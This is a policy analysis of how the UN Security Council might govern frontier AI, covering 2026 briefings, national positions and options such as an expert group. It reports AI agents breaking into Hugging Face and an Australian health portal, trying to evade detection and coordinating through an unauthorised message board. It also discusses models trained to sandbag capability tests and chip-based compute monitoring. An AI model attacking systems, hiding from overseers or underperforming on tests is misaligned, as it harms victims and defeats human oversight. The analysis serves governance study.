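| Bengio | A common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them; international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
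| Altman | Common standards for measuring what models can do and how dangerous they are; fast, accurate incident reports; secure channels for sharing newly found weaknesses |
| Amodei | Narrow agreements that every country can support; ways to check that states keep them; common tests for misuse and loss of control; notice of serious incidents |
| Delangue | Compulsory sharing of full records of what agents did; stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents; more open-source AI |

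Bengio was the most critical of the industry. According to Stanciuc, Bengio complained that companies admit their products carry catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions", and called for governments to license frontier AI. Bengio responded to the suspicion that the companies' warnings are marketing by saying that independent experts had confirmed how the agents behaved that summer. Bengio divided the dangers into catastrophic misuse, loss of control, and the concentration of power.

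Bengio also rejected the companies' claim that they would slow down if competition allowed it. "The race is not a law of nature", Bengio said, adding that the companies are able to slow down. That is true of the industry as a whole but less true of any one company, which would lose customers and researchers to its rivals if it slowed down alone. This strengthens Bengio's case for licensing, because a licensing requirement would apply to all of a country's developers at once.

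BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Altman told the Council the most important decisions about AI could not be made "by labs in San Francisco alone" and that governments accountable to their people had to shape them. He said companies should not build a system unless they had strong evidence that they could monitor it and keep it safe. He also wanted governments and the operators of power grids and other essential services to learn quickly about newly discovered threats. OpenAI itself fell well short of this when it was so slow to tell Australia about the breach of its health portal. His proposal would still be useful, and the delay is good evidence that voluntary reporting is not enough.

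Amodei started with AI's benefits, including a newly found molecular mechanism that might one day help to edit genes. He then identified two main risks. People could misuse AI, for example to develop biological weapons, and AI could advance faster than its developers can control it. He gave a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons as an example of a narrow agreement.

Such a ban would add less to the law than it seems to, because the Biological Weapons Convention and resolution 1540 already cover the development of these weapons by any method. A new agreement would be more valuable if it obliged developers to test whether their models can help with such weapons, which neither text requires. Amodei's other two proposals, on verification and common tests, would do more to bring about such testing but would be much harder to negotiate.

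Delangue spoke as the head of the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked. He wanted companies to share agent traces, which are records of each step an agent took that outside researchers could use to reconstruct an attack. He thought the greatest danger was unequal access to powerful AI, between attackers and defenders and between a few countries or companies and everyone else. He also criticised frightening stories about AI and describing it as if it were human. By contrast, the chair, Barrot, had compared the state of AI to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

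The four speakers agreed on incident reporting, but Delangue's call for open-source AI is hard to combine with Bengio's licensing. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, no regulator can withdraw it or stop someone from removing its safeguards. Delangue would reply that closed models leave hospitals and small countries dependent on a few firms for their defence. Both arguments have merit, but each speaker also had a stake in the outcome. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed ones and could more easily afford to pass official tests than a new competitor.

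None of the requests required the Council to use its special powers. Governments could agree on common tests or incident reports in almost any forum, and according to the published accounts, nobody asked for sanctions or a finding under Article 39. The companies seem to have wanted the Council mainly for its audience, which included ministers from several of the states that would have to agree. The meeting ended without an agreed text.

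### The debate of 24 November 2026

Two months later, during Latvia's presidency, the Council held an open debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. The debate covered drones, disinformation and AI in war, a return to the kind of broad agenda that France had avoided. Six days earlier, an informal expert group on technology, made up of Council members, had met for the first time.

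Guterres told the Council that its members had "a special duty" to stop competition over new technology from endangering peace, and that "killer robots" must have no place in the future. The deadline he had set in 2023 for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons was about to pass. Global Issues reports that about 100 countries had met in Geneva a week before the debate and failed to open the way to such a treaty.

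India, which is not on the Council, called for human oversight whenever armed forces use AI in conflict. It also suggested, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026), that the UN analyse satellite images and other data with AI to detect coming crises earlier. Governments that disagree about regulating AI can often support such uses, although states that expect the warnings to be about them may be less supportive.

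### The United States against global governance

The American position has changed more than any other since 2023. Under Joe Biden, the United States led negotiations on the General Assembly's first AI resolution, which passed without a vote, and chose AI as the theme of its Council presidency. Under Donald Trump, it has opposed international control of AI at both of the Council's September meetings.

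Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, presented the new policy in September 2025. According to *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic commentary from the Lexington Institute, he spoke for less than five minutes and made clear that the UN would not dictate American policy on AI. A year later, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, he returned with much the same message. He said that fears about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global structures, and that dialogue about AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

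Trump was blunter that week, calling AI oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). The heads of two leading American AI companies were about to ask the Council for common standards, so the government openly disagreed with the industry it was defending.

The United States argues that fast development brings benefits, which Kratsios offered to share with "allies and partners", and fears that international bodies would slow it down. That fear is reasonable when applied to a new global regulator, which could be slow and would give rivals of the United States a say in rules that apply mostly to American companies. But the executives had asked the Council for common tests and quick incident reports, not for a pause. Those measures would burden developers much less, and Kratsios's argument against a global regulator does not apply to them.

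The United States also seems willing to make AI agreements with fewer parties. The Center on International Cooperation noted a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents in the same period. So the American objection is mainly to rules made by many states, and much less to exchanging information with China, the one country whose AI industry can compete with its own. If that is right, American diplomats may accept a Council text that supports incident reporting more readily than one that mentions governance.

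### China for shared governance, but without barriers

China has been more consistent. In July 2023 its ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Council that "a certain developed country" was building exclusive clubs and obstructing other countries' technology in pursuit of "technological hegemony". The South China Morning Post's *China hits out at 'a certain country'* reports that he wanted developing countries to have equal access to AI. His successor, Fu Cong, made almost the same complaint in September 2026, this time about "digital hegemony".

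In his September speech, summarised in Chinese by Xinhua (2026), Fu argued that AI was so deeply embedded in global supply chains that each country should be free to choose its own products and suppliers. He said forcing countries to take sides would hold back poorer ones and create incompatible systems and technical standards, which he described as a security danger in itself. He called for better regulation and emergency plans, cross-border cooperation, action against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI, and human control over final decisions in military uses. China also wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with more say for developing countries.

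Chinese Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu made a similar appeal a year earlier, saying the world urgently needed a consensus on global governance (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting*, 2025). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) presents China as open to international oversight within the UN and the United States as opposing it.

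The contrast is real, but it can make China sound keener on Council action than it is. Fu spoke of the UN as a whole. China can expect support from many developing countries in the General Assembly, where no member has a veto, but in the Council the United States could block anything aimed at itself. Much of what China asks for would also loosen controls on AI. Its complaints about barriers are largely about American limits on advanced chip exports, and more open-source AI would suit its leading companies, which already publish many of their models.

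In November Fu also warned against "overstretching the concept of national security", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). This too is chiefly a reply to American export controls, but the principle would make it harder to argue that the Council should treat frontier AI as a threat to the peace.

The newest element in China's policy is the World AI Cooperation Organization, created in Shanghai on China's initiative. Fu told the Council that it was the first intergovernmental organisation for AI and invited other countries to join. It may be useful to states that want training and technology. But it is in tension with China's view that the UN should be the main channel, because China will probably have more influence in a body it started and hosts than it has at the UN.

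### Russia for national control and other forums

Russia doubted from the start that the Council should be discussing AI. In July 2023 its deputy ambassador said that too little was known about the risks to treat AI as a source of global instability, and that experts should first discuss the matter in specialised forums for as long as they needed. Russia made a similar argument in September 2026, saying that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, and that international discussions should be inclusive, based on consensus and held between governments. Russia presumably aimed the last condition at meetings like the one in September, where company executives spoke before most governments did.

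The Russian mission also gave a more political reason. In a statement reported by the Russian legal news agency RAPSI (2026), it argued that Western countries predominate in the Council and would use their position to impose a self-serving approach on everyone else and preserve their lead in AI.

This argument is weak when applied to the Council. Six of the fifteen members in 2026 belong to the Western group or the EU or are close American allies in NATO (Denmark, France, Greece, Latvia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and a resolution needs nine votes. Russia can also veto any resolution and withhold its consent from any presidential statement. The six also disagree with each other about AI, since France and the United Kingdom want common rules that the United States rejects. Russia has a stronger argument when it says that most of the world has no seat on the Council.

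In November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic matters, approved a Russian draft resolution on governing AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), and the full Assembly was due to consider it in December. Russia's deputy ambassador Dmitry Chumakov said the draft's supporters wanted to build their digital future without taking orders from a few countries and companies.

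The Russian draft has 13 points, one of which calls for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. It leaves out military uses, the part of the subject closest to the Council's work. The vote is also hard to reconcile with Russia's insistence on consensus. In 2024 the Assembly adopted its first two general resolutions on AI, one led by the United States and the other by China, without a vote. Russia went ahead with a text that fewer than half of the UN's 193 members supported.

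Even so, the draft shows that Russia is open to some international texts on AI. But it objects to writing them in the Council, as it has for years with texts on cyberattacks.

### France and the United Kingdom for common safeguards

Among the permanent members, France and the United Kingdom most clearly agreed with the company heads in September 2026. Barrot argued that AI should become more capable only as fast as people learn to understand, assess and control its risks. He urged states to write rules together within the UN, strengthen supervision and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. He compared AI to nuclear energy, which states had regulated to "make the most of its potential and avoid the worst".

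The nuclear comparison gives reason for optimism about what governments can agree on, but less about how quickly they can agree, since the IAEA was founded eleven years after the Baruch Plan was proposed.

The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, based his argument on the executives' testimony. He told members that the executives were saying the world could not rely on them to prevent a disaster, and that "We cannot ignore them because they are right." He wanted governments to make sure that AI is safe, that companies are open about their work, and that countries are better prepared for accidents. He said people would enjoy the full benefits of AI only once these protections were in place, which is almost the reverse of the American view that the protections threaten the benefits.

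France and the United Kingdom have not always been so close on AI. At the AI summit that France hosted in Paris in February 2025, French leaders put much of the emphasis on investment, and the United Kingdom joined the United States in refusing to sign the final declaration. The British government said the text was too vague about global governance and did not adequately address national security. By September 2026 France had moved towards the concern with safety that the United Kingdom had promoted in 2023, when it held the first international AI safety summit and the Council's first meeting on AI.

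France and the United Kingdom still prefer somewhat different routes. France looks to the UN, while Miliband promised to put control of AI at the centre of the G20, a group of large economies that the United Kingdom will lead in 2027, and to seek a single set of global standards there. The G20 includes the United States, China, India, Japan and South Korea, so it represents the AI industry better than the Council does. But it works by consensus and cannot bind anyone, and an American government that rejects global standards at the UN has little reason to accept them at the G20. Most of the Council's elected members in 2026 do not belong to the G20 as individual states.

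### The elected members and Brazil's warning

Among those elected members, Liberia made the clearest argument for Council involvement. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) quotes its ambassador, Lewis Brown, as saying that any technology affecting war, sovereignty and geopolitical stability is "squarely within the purview of the Council". He wanted members to organise a common defence before a disaster happened, though he warned against regulating AI both too much and too little. His test is broad enough to bring satellites, microchips and oil drilling within the Council's purview, which few members would accept.

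Brazil had set out the opposing case in July 2023, when it was an elected member. It argued that companies had developed AI mostly for civilian purposes, so it was too early to treat the technology mainly as a matter of peace and security, which diplomats call "securitising" it. Brazil considered the General Assembly, where every state has a seat, the better place for long-term work on AI, and worried that the Council would take over the discussion.

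Brazil's warning is still a good reason to keep the Council out of most AI policy. If the Council's fifteen members treated questions about schools, jobs or medical software as security matters, they would shut out the countries that most need access to the technology, and they might encourage governments to restrict harmless trade. China made a partly similar complaint about overstretching national security, although it had a much larger AI industry to protect than Brazil did.

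But Brazil accepted that military uses of AI would affect peace and that the Council should be ready to respond to incidents, much as it has argued about cyberattacks. In 2023 such incidents were mostly hypothetical. By September 2026 AI agents had broken into a company and a government portal, and France had limited its meeting to frontier AI and the dangers of misuse and loss of control. That subject is much narrower than the one Brazil objected to, and a government could hold Brazil's 2023 view and still support France's meeting.

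## Why is AI hard for the Council to deal with?

Even when the Council limits itself to frontier AI, as it did in September 2026, it faces several practical difficulties. Most of them predate AI, and a few would remain even if every member wanted to act.

### The leading developers' governments have vetoes

The United States and China are home to the leading AI developers, and either government can veto a resolution that would restrain them. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. But a government with a veto can block a resolution even when it is isolated.

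The veto protects the permanent members' nuclear weapons in the same way. All five have them, and the Council has never ordered any of the five to give one up. It still acted against Iraq, North Korea and Iran, because the five had a common interest in keeping nuclear weapons from everyone else. Their common interest in keeping AI from others is weaker, because American companies want to sell their systems to as many countries as possible and Chinese companies give many of theirs away.

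The best reply is that a resolution on AI need not target either country. Terrorists who used AI to make a pathogen would endanger both, and neither would lose anything from a resolution against a group that tried. Their narrow deal on AI incidents, which the Center on International Cooperation noted in October, suggests that they can see some common dangers. But this reply hardly applies to the risk of losing control of AI, since the most capable systems are in the leading developers' own laboratories.

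### The Council addresses states, but companies build the systems

The Council can reach a company only through the governments of the countries where it operates. In the Australian case, OpenAI ran the agent, recorded the breach and decided when to tell the victim. Security Council Report describes a similar problem with the internet, where private ownership of much of the infrastructure makes it harder for governments to put agreed rules into practice.

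The Council has worked this way for decades, as with asset freezes and resolution 1540. An AI company, though, may know far more about its models than its own government does. Governments owned their nuclear weapons and knew what was in their arsenals, but for an unreleased AI model they depend largely on what the developer tells them.

Space law has a precedent for this. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union wanted to allow only governments into space, while the United States wanted to allow private companies too. Under their compromise, which became part of the Outer Space Treaty, a state is internationally responsible for what its companies do in space and must authorise and continually supervise them.

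No treaty does this for AI, but the technology doesn't prevent one. Licensing would have much the same effect at national level. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* also called for compulsory liability insurance and for developers to show independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as to release. The developer's home government would then have to know about dangerous tests, and the Council could question that government.

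The most capable AI systems come from companies with offices, bank accounts and data centres. The American and Chinese governments already have legal authority over the developers on their territory, so the difficulty is mostly whether they choose to use it. A model that volunteers in thirty countries built and published together would be much harder to deal with, because no single government could license it.

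### Who is responsible if nobody gave the order?

Attribution means working out who carried out an attack and who is answerable for it. Security Council Report explains that this is hard online because attackers can route traffic through other people's machines or plant clues that point to someone else, and the evidence is often spread across several countries. Even if investigators trace an attack to one computer, they may not learn who ordered it. To hold a state responsible, the victim must show a "clear and compelling connection", for example that the state controlled or funded the activity, or at least knew about it and tolerated it.

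All this was true when Georgia's case reached the Council in 2020. With AI agents, it is also possible that nobody gave an order, as in the Australian case. Developers often cannot fully explain why a model did what it did. UN advisers have raised the possibility of systems that nobody could meaningfully attribute to any person, company or state.

Both of the main incidents in 2026 were resolved easily because OpenAI admitted its role. A developer with more to hide might have said nothing, and Bengio told the Council that the agents themselves had tried to evade detection. A state that ordered an attack could also exploit the new uncertainty by claiming that its agent had malfunctioned, much as states have blamed rogue officers in the past.

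However, a state can be responsible under international law for harm it did not order. In January 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor fell out of orbit and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. The crash was an accident, but the Soviet Union later paid Canada three million Canadian dollars. In 1980 the International Court of Justice ruled on the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran by militants. It found no proof that the militants had initially acted for the Iranian state, but held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy and for later endorsing their actions.

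Every AI agent so far has also had someone who built it and someone who paid for the computers it ran on. If the developer keeps full records, investigators may be able to reconstruct an agent's attack in more detail than a human hacker's. Hugging Face, for example, counted thousands of separate actions.

The Council can find a threat to the peace without identifying a culprit. It did so over the Ebola epidemic, which no one had caused on purpose. Attribution matters more when the Council wants to impose sanctions, because it has to decide whom to sanction.

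### The danger may appear too late

Security Council Report warns that the dangers of a new technology may become clear only once it is widely used, when they are harder to contain. The Council mostly reacts to events, so it might have few options left by the time those dangers are clear. The Stimson Center complains that UN bodies with procedures from "an era of telegrams" face problems that move as fast as algorithms.

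The Council also acted late on older dangers, including Ebola and North Korea's nuclear programme, but it has sometimes acted early. It adopted Resolution 1540 before any terrorist had set off a nuclear bomb. In December 1992 it sent peacekeepers to Macedonia to stop the Yugoslav wars from spreading there. The mission was widely regarded as a success, but it ended in 1999 when China vetoed its renewal, a few weeks after Macedonia had recognised Taiwan.

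AI leaves the Council less time to respond. The attack on Hugging Face took five days, while the Council needed months to agree on a resolution about COVID-19. The incidents of 2026 also suggest that the usual warning about deployment is too optimistic. OpenAI was still testing the unreleased prototype that took part in the attack, and outsiders know least about a model at that stage.

The developer, the data centre and the national authorities would have to switch off a runaway agent, not the Council. The Council would be useful before an emergency, by obliging governments to prepare, and afterwards, if a government refused to act or blamed a rival. It can meet within hours in a crisis. Some warnings have also come in time, since the incidents in 2026 did limited damage and gave governments a reason to discuss worse ones.

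### Nobody can yet supply agreed facts

For nuclear programmes, the Council can usually start from a report by the IAEA. The agency's inspectors can measure uranium, and the plants that enrich it are large and need special equipment. A trained AI model is a set of computer files that someone can copy onto a few storage drives. An inspector who counted the original files afterwards would find nothing missing, and no agency has the authority to look for the copies.

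Biological weapons come closest to posing the same problems as AI. Germs also multiply, a small laboratory is easy to hide, and there is no standing inspectorate for them. But growing and handling a dangerous germ takes skill and equipment that copying a file does not.

The most promising approach is to check the hardware, because training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that rival states will not limit their AI programmes unless they can see that the others are doing the same. Ordinary inspections could reveal technical secrets, and no inspector has the trust of all the major powers, so the paper proposes building the checks into the chips themselves.

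Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that would monitor everything going in and out. The second processor could sign statements about how the chip had been used, and many of these could be combined into a single claim, for example that training a model had used less than a certain amount of computing. A rival government could check the signature without seeing the model. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret signing key and could also disable the chip permanently.

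The same devices could confirm roughly where chips are, or block very large jobs that lack a valid licence. They could also stop working unless the owner installed an update every three months or so. The power to change the rules could belong to the chip's owner alone or to a group of states acting together.

This method could give the Council evidence that China and the United States might both accept, because anyone could examine the design. But it is still a proposal. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version can be built, though they expect early ones to be less secure. Governments would also have to trust the whole supply chain. The method would cover only the most advanced AI, and owners would have to replace or modify chips already in use.

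Testing what a model can do is harder than measuring how much computing went into it. A developer could train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous skills, and Petrie and colleagues say preventing this is a very difficult, unsolved problem. The chips might be able to show that no such training took place, but it would be hard to do this without exposing the secrets the system is meant to protect. The amount of computing a developer used is also a poor guide to whether its agents will follow instructions.

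*Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei was still asking countries at the Council to work out how to verify what models can do. Incidents are easier to establish than capabilities because there is usually a victim with its own records. As the General Assembly opened that month, the UN's scientific panel on AI published an account of the Hugging Face attack, including how the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. This account is the nearest thing the Council has to an inspectors' report, although the panel cannot enter a laboratory or demand a company's records.

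### The Council has no AI specialists of its own

Council members are represented by diplomats, and most elected members have small missions in New York that cover dozens of subjects. For technical expertise, the Council has relied on the IAEA and the OPCW, temporary inspection teams, and the expert groups that help its committees. It has never employed its own nuclear physicists as permanent staff. There has been no equivalent source of expertise for AI, so members have learned about it mainly from the guests that each president invites, some of whom run AI companies.

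Security Council Report traces part of the problem to the way the UN divides its work. One forum discusses autonomous weapons, another cyber threats, and others science and disarmament, but nobody combines their findings for the Council. After the 2024 presidential statement on science, Switzerland and other members wanted the Secretary-General to provide analytical reports on the subject, but they did not get them.

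This difficulty is probably the easiest to fix. The UN already has a scientific panel on AI, and an informal expert group of Council members began meeting in November 2026. Better advice would help smaller members most, because the United States, China and the United Kingdom have AI specialists at home to brief their diplomats. It would also help members decide which AI issues the Council should take up. The Stimson Center found the topics raised in the 2025 debate so varied that it urged the Council to narrow its focus.

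But expert findings do not always settle disputes in the Council. The Council had such findings on chemical attacks in Syria, and Russia still ended the investigators' work.

### The five gaps in *Aware but Unwired*

The study by the Center on International Cooperation at New York University covers much of the same ground. It lists five gaps:

- Members have no regular, organised source of technical advice on AI risks.
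- They do not consistently consider AI when they discuss particular countries.
- The Council's existing bodies struggle to establish who is responsible for harm involving AI.
- The Council has not worked out how AI bears on a finding of a threat to the peace under Article 39.
- It has fallen behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as mediation and monitoring sanctions.

The Center gives two main arguments for this list. First, the Council was built for identifiable actors, conduct that can be traced to them, and threats its members can recognise. Conflicts involving AI often do not fit this pattern. If armed forces automate decisions about whom to strike, it becomes harder to say who was responsible for a civilian's death. Cheaper tools for hacking and disinformation let more people cause trouble without an army, and companies run many of the systems involved.

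The second argument is that the rest of the UN has moved ahead of the Council. The General Assembly regularly discusses military AI, and new scientific bodies are producing advice, but the Council has no systematic way to use any of this work.

The argument about the rest of the UN is stronger, because a year after the General Assembly created its scientific panel, the Council still had no regular briefing from it. The argument about what the Council was built for held in 1945, but the Council has since dealt with terrorists, pirates and an epidemic, none of which fitted the original plan very well.

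The gap on Article 39 may also be partly deliberate. The Council has never defined a threat to the peace, and that vagueness let it act on Ebola. Discussing in advance what sort of AI incident would qualify might save members time in an emergency, but a strict definition could exclude an incident that nobody had foreseen.

### Bad design or lack of political will?

Some technical problems would remain even if all five permanent members wanted the Council to act on AI. The members could arrange technical advice within months and make their own companies report to them. But they would still struggle to trace some attacks, and they would have no reliable way to find copied models or test for hidden abilities. The Council would face these problems under any voting rules.

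The Council's history suggests that the permanent members' willingness to act matters more than the Council's design. When they wanted a tool that did not exist, they usually found a way to create it. Within weeks of the attacks of September 2001, the Council required all states to act against terrorist financing. It has also created courts and sent weapons inspectors to Iraq, although the Charter mentions neither.

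The Center partly concedes this. It considers a new AI committee or agenda item unrealistic because the permanent members do not agree on one, so it looks to better use of existing tools. That disagreement is a political obstacle, which the word "unwired" slightly understates.

Yet the veto means that even mild reluctance from one permanent member can block the Council, where other bodies could act despite the disagreement. Russia's draft on AI passed a General Assembly committee with 57 votes against it, but a single veto would have stopped it in the Council.

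### If the United States and China agreed

The concentration of AI in two countries with vetoes could also make it easier to regulate. Two governments have authority over most of the leading frontier AI developers, whereas an agreement on greenhouse gases needs action by dozens of large economies, and almost any country can train hackers. If the two governments agreed on a safety rule, they could apply it at home straight away, and a Council resolution could extend it to every other state.

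Nuclear diplomacy offers some support for this view. In August 1967, during the Vietnam War, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The following June, both voted for a Council resolution that welcomed promises to help any non-nuclear state in the treaty that came under nuclear attack. The two governments distrusted each other deeply, but both wanted fewer countries to have the bomb. In September 2026, Altman told the Council that countries "who compete and don't always like each other" had cooperated over powerful technologies before, according to BNN Bloomberg.

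The two countries would need the Council mainly to deal with other countries, since they have already agreed a deal on incidents without it. A bilateral deal cannot oblige the United Arab Emirates to inspect a data centre or South Korea to stop a shipment of memory chips, but a binding resolution can. The Council could also impose sanctions on a government that sheltered a developer trying to escape the rules.

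The comparison with 1967 has limits. France and China already had nuclear weapons and did not join the treaty until 1992, so even a deal between the two strongest powers left important gaps. Today, anyone who has downloaded a capable model can keep using it whatever the two governments decide. Their lead could also shrink, making an agreement less effective the longer they wait.

Other states might see such an agreement as a way for two rich countries to protect their advantage. India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly for that reason. According to Borenstein and Peltz, Altman and Amodei asked the world to make sure that no single company or country controls the power of AI. It would be hard to persuade the elected members to support an American and Chinese draft that limited only other countries' AI, and the draft could not pass without some of their votes.

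## What could the Council do about AI under its present rules?

The Council could do a good deal about AI without any change to the Charter. But the steps that need the least agreement are not binding, and either the United States or China can veto a binding resolution. Other bodies have also started work on AI, so the Council can usefully take on only part of the subject.

### Who else is at work

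The General Assembly's scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI Governance give all governments the same evidence and a place to discuss it. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres told the Council on 24 November 2026 that governments should use both to agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common methods of checking its risks. He wanted this to lead to an international framework for managing those risks, with "credible and independent oversight".

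Both bodies cover non-military AI, according to Security Council Report. The Assembly has discussed military AI separately since its December 2024 resolution, and those discussions are at an early stage.

Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so one government can block a treaty that all the others want. After falling short there in November 2026, the countries that want a binding treaty could go to the General Assembly, which can adopt one by vote. It adopted the Arms Trade Treaty that way in April 2013, a few days after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked a consensus. But major arms producers can stay outside a treaty they dislike. Russia never signed the Arms Trade Treaty, and the United States never ratified it.

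The United States and China have a narrow bilateral deal on AI incidents, as the Center on International Cooperation noted, but it does little to help a third country such as Australia after the breach of its health portal.

For a wider arrangement, governments could write a treaty on AI incidents like the one on nuclear accidents. Within five months of the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, they had negotiated a convention that obliges a state to notify others quickly of an accident that could affect them. They did this through the IAEA, without the Security Council.

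Unlike these bodies, the Council can bind a government that refuses to join a treaty, and it runs sanctions and peacekeeping missions. It would also have to respond if an AI incident brought two countries close to war.

### The small arms model

Security Council Report suggests the division of work on small arms as a model for cyber threats. The same division would suit AI, because it addresses the complaint that fifteen states should not write rules for everyone.

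In 2001 a UN conference called by the General Assembly adopted a Programme of Action on small arms. Governments promised to regulate guns, guard their stockpiles, and mark weapons so that investigators could trace them. The Council then left the general rules alone and dealt with small arms one conflict at a time. It banned arms supplies to particular countries or armed groups, appointed experts to find the supply routes, and in some cases froze the assets of people who broke an embargo. It also told its peacekeepers in countries including Sierra Leone, Liberia and Haiti to help disarm fighters.

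The Council could apply its existing arms embargo on Darfur, in Sudan, to AI. The embargo covers weapons and related equipment of all types. If the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) bought software that picks targets for their drones, the Council's experts could reasonably treat the sale as a breach, trace the supplier and propose sanctions on it. The Council would not have to define AI or decide what armies in general may do with it.

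The model depends on the Assembly doing its part, and nothing as detailed as the Programme of Action exists yet for military AI. The two bodies also cooperated less on small arms than the model implies. In 2002 the Secretary-General recommended closer contact between them. In 2005 he reported that there was still "no structured interaction" and proposed a small joint committee, which governments never set up. The Council issued six presidential statements on small arms between 1999 and 2007, then mostly ignored the subject for several years.

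### How much agreement each option needs

The table ranks the main options from the least agreement needed to the most.

| Option | Who has to agree | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Raising an incident in closed consultations | One member | Nobody, in practice |
| Voluntary pledge | The members that sign it | Nobody |
| Informal expert group | A chair and willing participants | Nobody |
| Arria-formula meeting | One or more members, and their guests | Nobody |
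| Formal meeting on an incident | Nine members, if someone objects | Seven members |
| Resolution asking for regular reports | Nine members, with no veto | Any permanent member, or seven members |
| Presidential statement | All fifteen members | Any member |
| Binding duties like those in resolution 1540 | Nine members, with no veto, and then governments that carry them out | Any permanent member, or seven members |
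| Enforcement of an AI treaty | The treaty's members, then the Council in each case | Any permanent member, or seven members |

A presidential statement can be harder to get than a resolution, because a member that dislikes a resolution can abstain and let it pass.

### The informal expert group

The newest of these options, an informal expert group on technology, peace and security, is already in use. Security Council Report proposed the group in March 2026, and it first met on 18 November, according to Global Issues. The Council does not have to adopt a text to create such a group. One or more members offer to chair it and consult the others, and a government that dislikes the subject can stay away.

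The precedent is a group on the protection of civilians, which the United Kingdom started in January 2009 after a recommendation from the Secretary-General. It usually meets shortly before the Council renews a peacekeeping mission. The UN's humanitarian office tells members' diplomats about the dangers to civilians in the country where the mission operates and suggests what the Council might do. The diplomats don't negotiate at these meetings, but they use what they hear when they negotiate the mission's new mandate. In some informal groups, the chairs circulate a summary that doesn't attribute positions to anyone, so members don't have to agree on its wording.

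The technology group could work in the same way. Security Council Report suggests that the UN's disarmament office coordinate it and bring in sanctions experts, counter-terrorism staff, peacekeepers and companies. Before the Council renews a mission, for example, officials might describe faked recordings of local commanders that nearly restarted fighting. A member could then propose a sentence asking the mission to track such recordings. Members would still have to negotiate that sentence as usual, and any permanent member could object.

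Frontier AI fits this routine less well, because an escaped agent does not belong to any country on the Council's agenda. But the group can also meet on general themes or after a serious incident. It would be far too slow to help stop an attack, but after one like the attack on Hugging Face, it could hear from the victim, the developer and the scientific panel before governments had settled on rival versions of what happened.

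The group's membership will change only six weeks after its first meeting, when five of the Council's ten elected members leave on 31 December 2026 (People's Daily, *5 countries elected non-permanent members to UN Security Council*, 2026). The 2009 group probably benefited from being founded by a permanent member. A group that relied on elected members alone would need new chairs at least every two years.

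Informal groups can continue after a draft fails in the Council. Germany and other members started one on climate and security in 2020. The group did not persuade Russia to let the climate draft through, but it continued after Russia vetoed the draft in December 2021.

The Center on International Cooperation reached similar conclusions in September 2026. It wants the Council to hold regular briefings on AI, consider AI whenever members discuss a particular country, and make more use of its existing experts to monitor violations that involve technology. The expert group can help with the first two. For the third, the Secretary-General could propose people who understand AI when sanctions panels have vacancies. That would not require new wording in a resolution, but the sanctions committee could still object to the names.

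### Voluntary pledges

A few members can also promise to raise a subject whenever they can. Ireland, Kenya and Mexico did this for women, peace and security in August 2021, just before they held the presidency in three consecutive months. Four more members made a similar pledge that December, and more than 20 current and former members, including permanent ones, have since joined. Security Council Report found that the results were uneven and that in recent years the initiative has often amounted to strategy meetings and joint press appearances.

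For technology, it suggests that members promise to hold an annual open debate, ask UN officials to cover technology when they report on particular countries, and call meetings after serious cyber incidents. Each president would also write a short handover note for later presidents, so that new elected members would not have to start again.

Early 2027 would suit such a pledge. By alphabetical order, Portugal should preside in January, Russia in February, Trinidad and Tobago in March and the United Kingdom in April. Portugal proposed at the 2025 debate that peacekeeping missions use AI to analyse risks, Trinidad and Tobago campaigned for its seat partly on AI, and the United Kingdom convened the Council's first meeting on it. Russia would be unlikely to join the pledge.

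Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece made a vague pledge of this sort in a joint statement in December 2025. They promised to "remain seized of the implications of AI" for the Council's work, as the Stimson Center quotes it, but took no position on how to govern the technology. It would be hard for them to break that promise, or for others to tell whether they had kept it. From January 2027, France will be the only one of the four still on the Council.

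The five permanent members could make a more important pledge, that only human beings will decide whether to use their nuclear weapons. Guterres told the Council in November that humans alone should make that decision and that connecting AI to the systems that control nuclear weapons was "a recipe for catastrophe", according to Xinhua. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on this principle for their two countries in November 2024. All five members could make the pledge in a joint statement, which would not need a vote.

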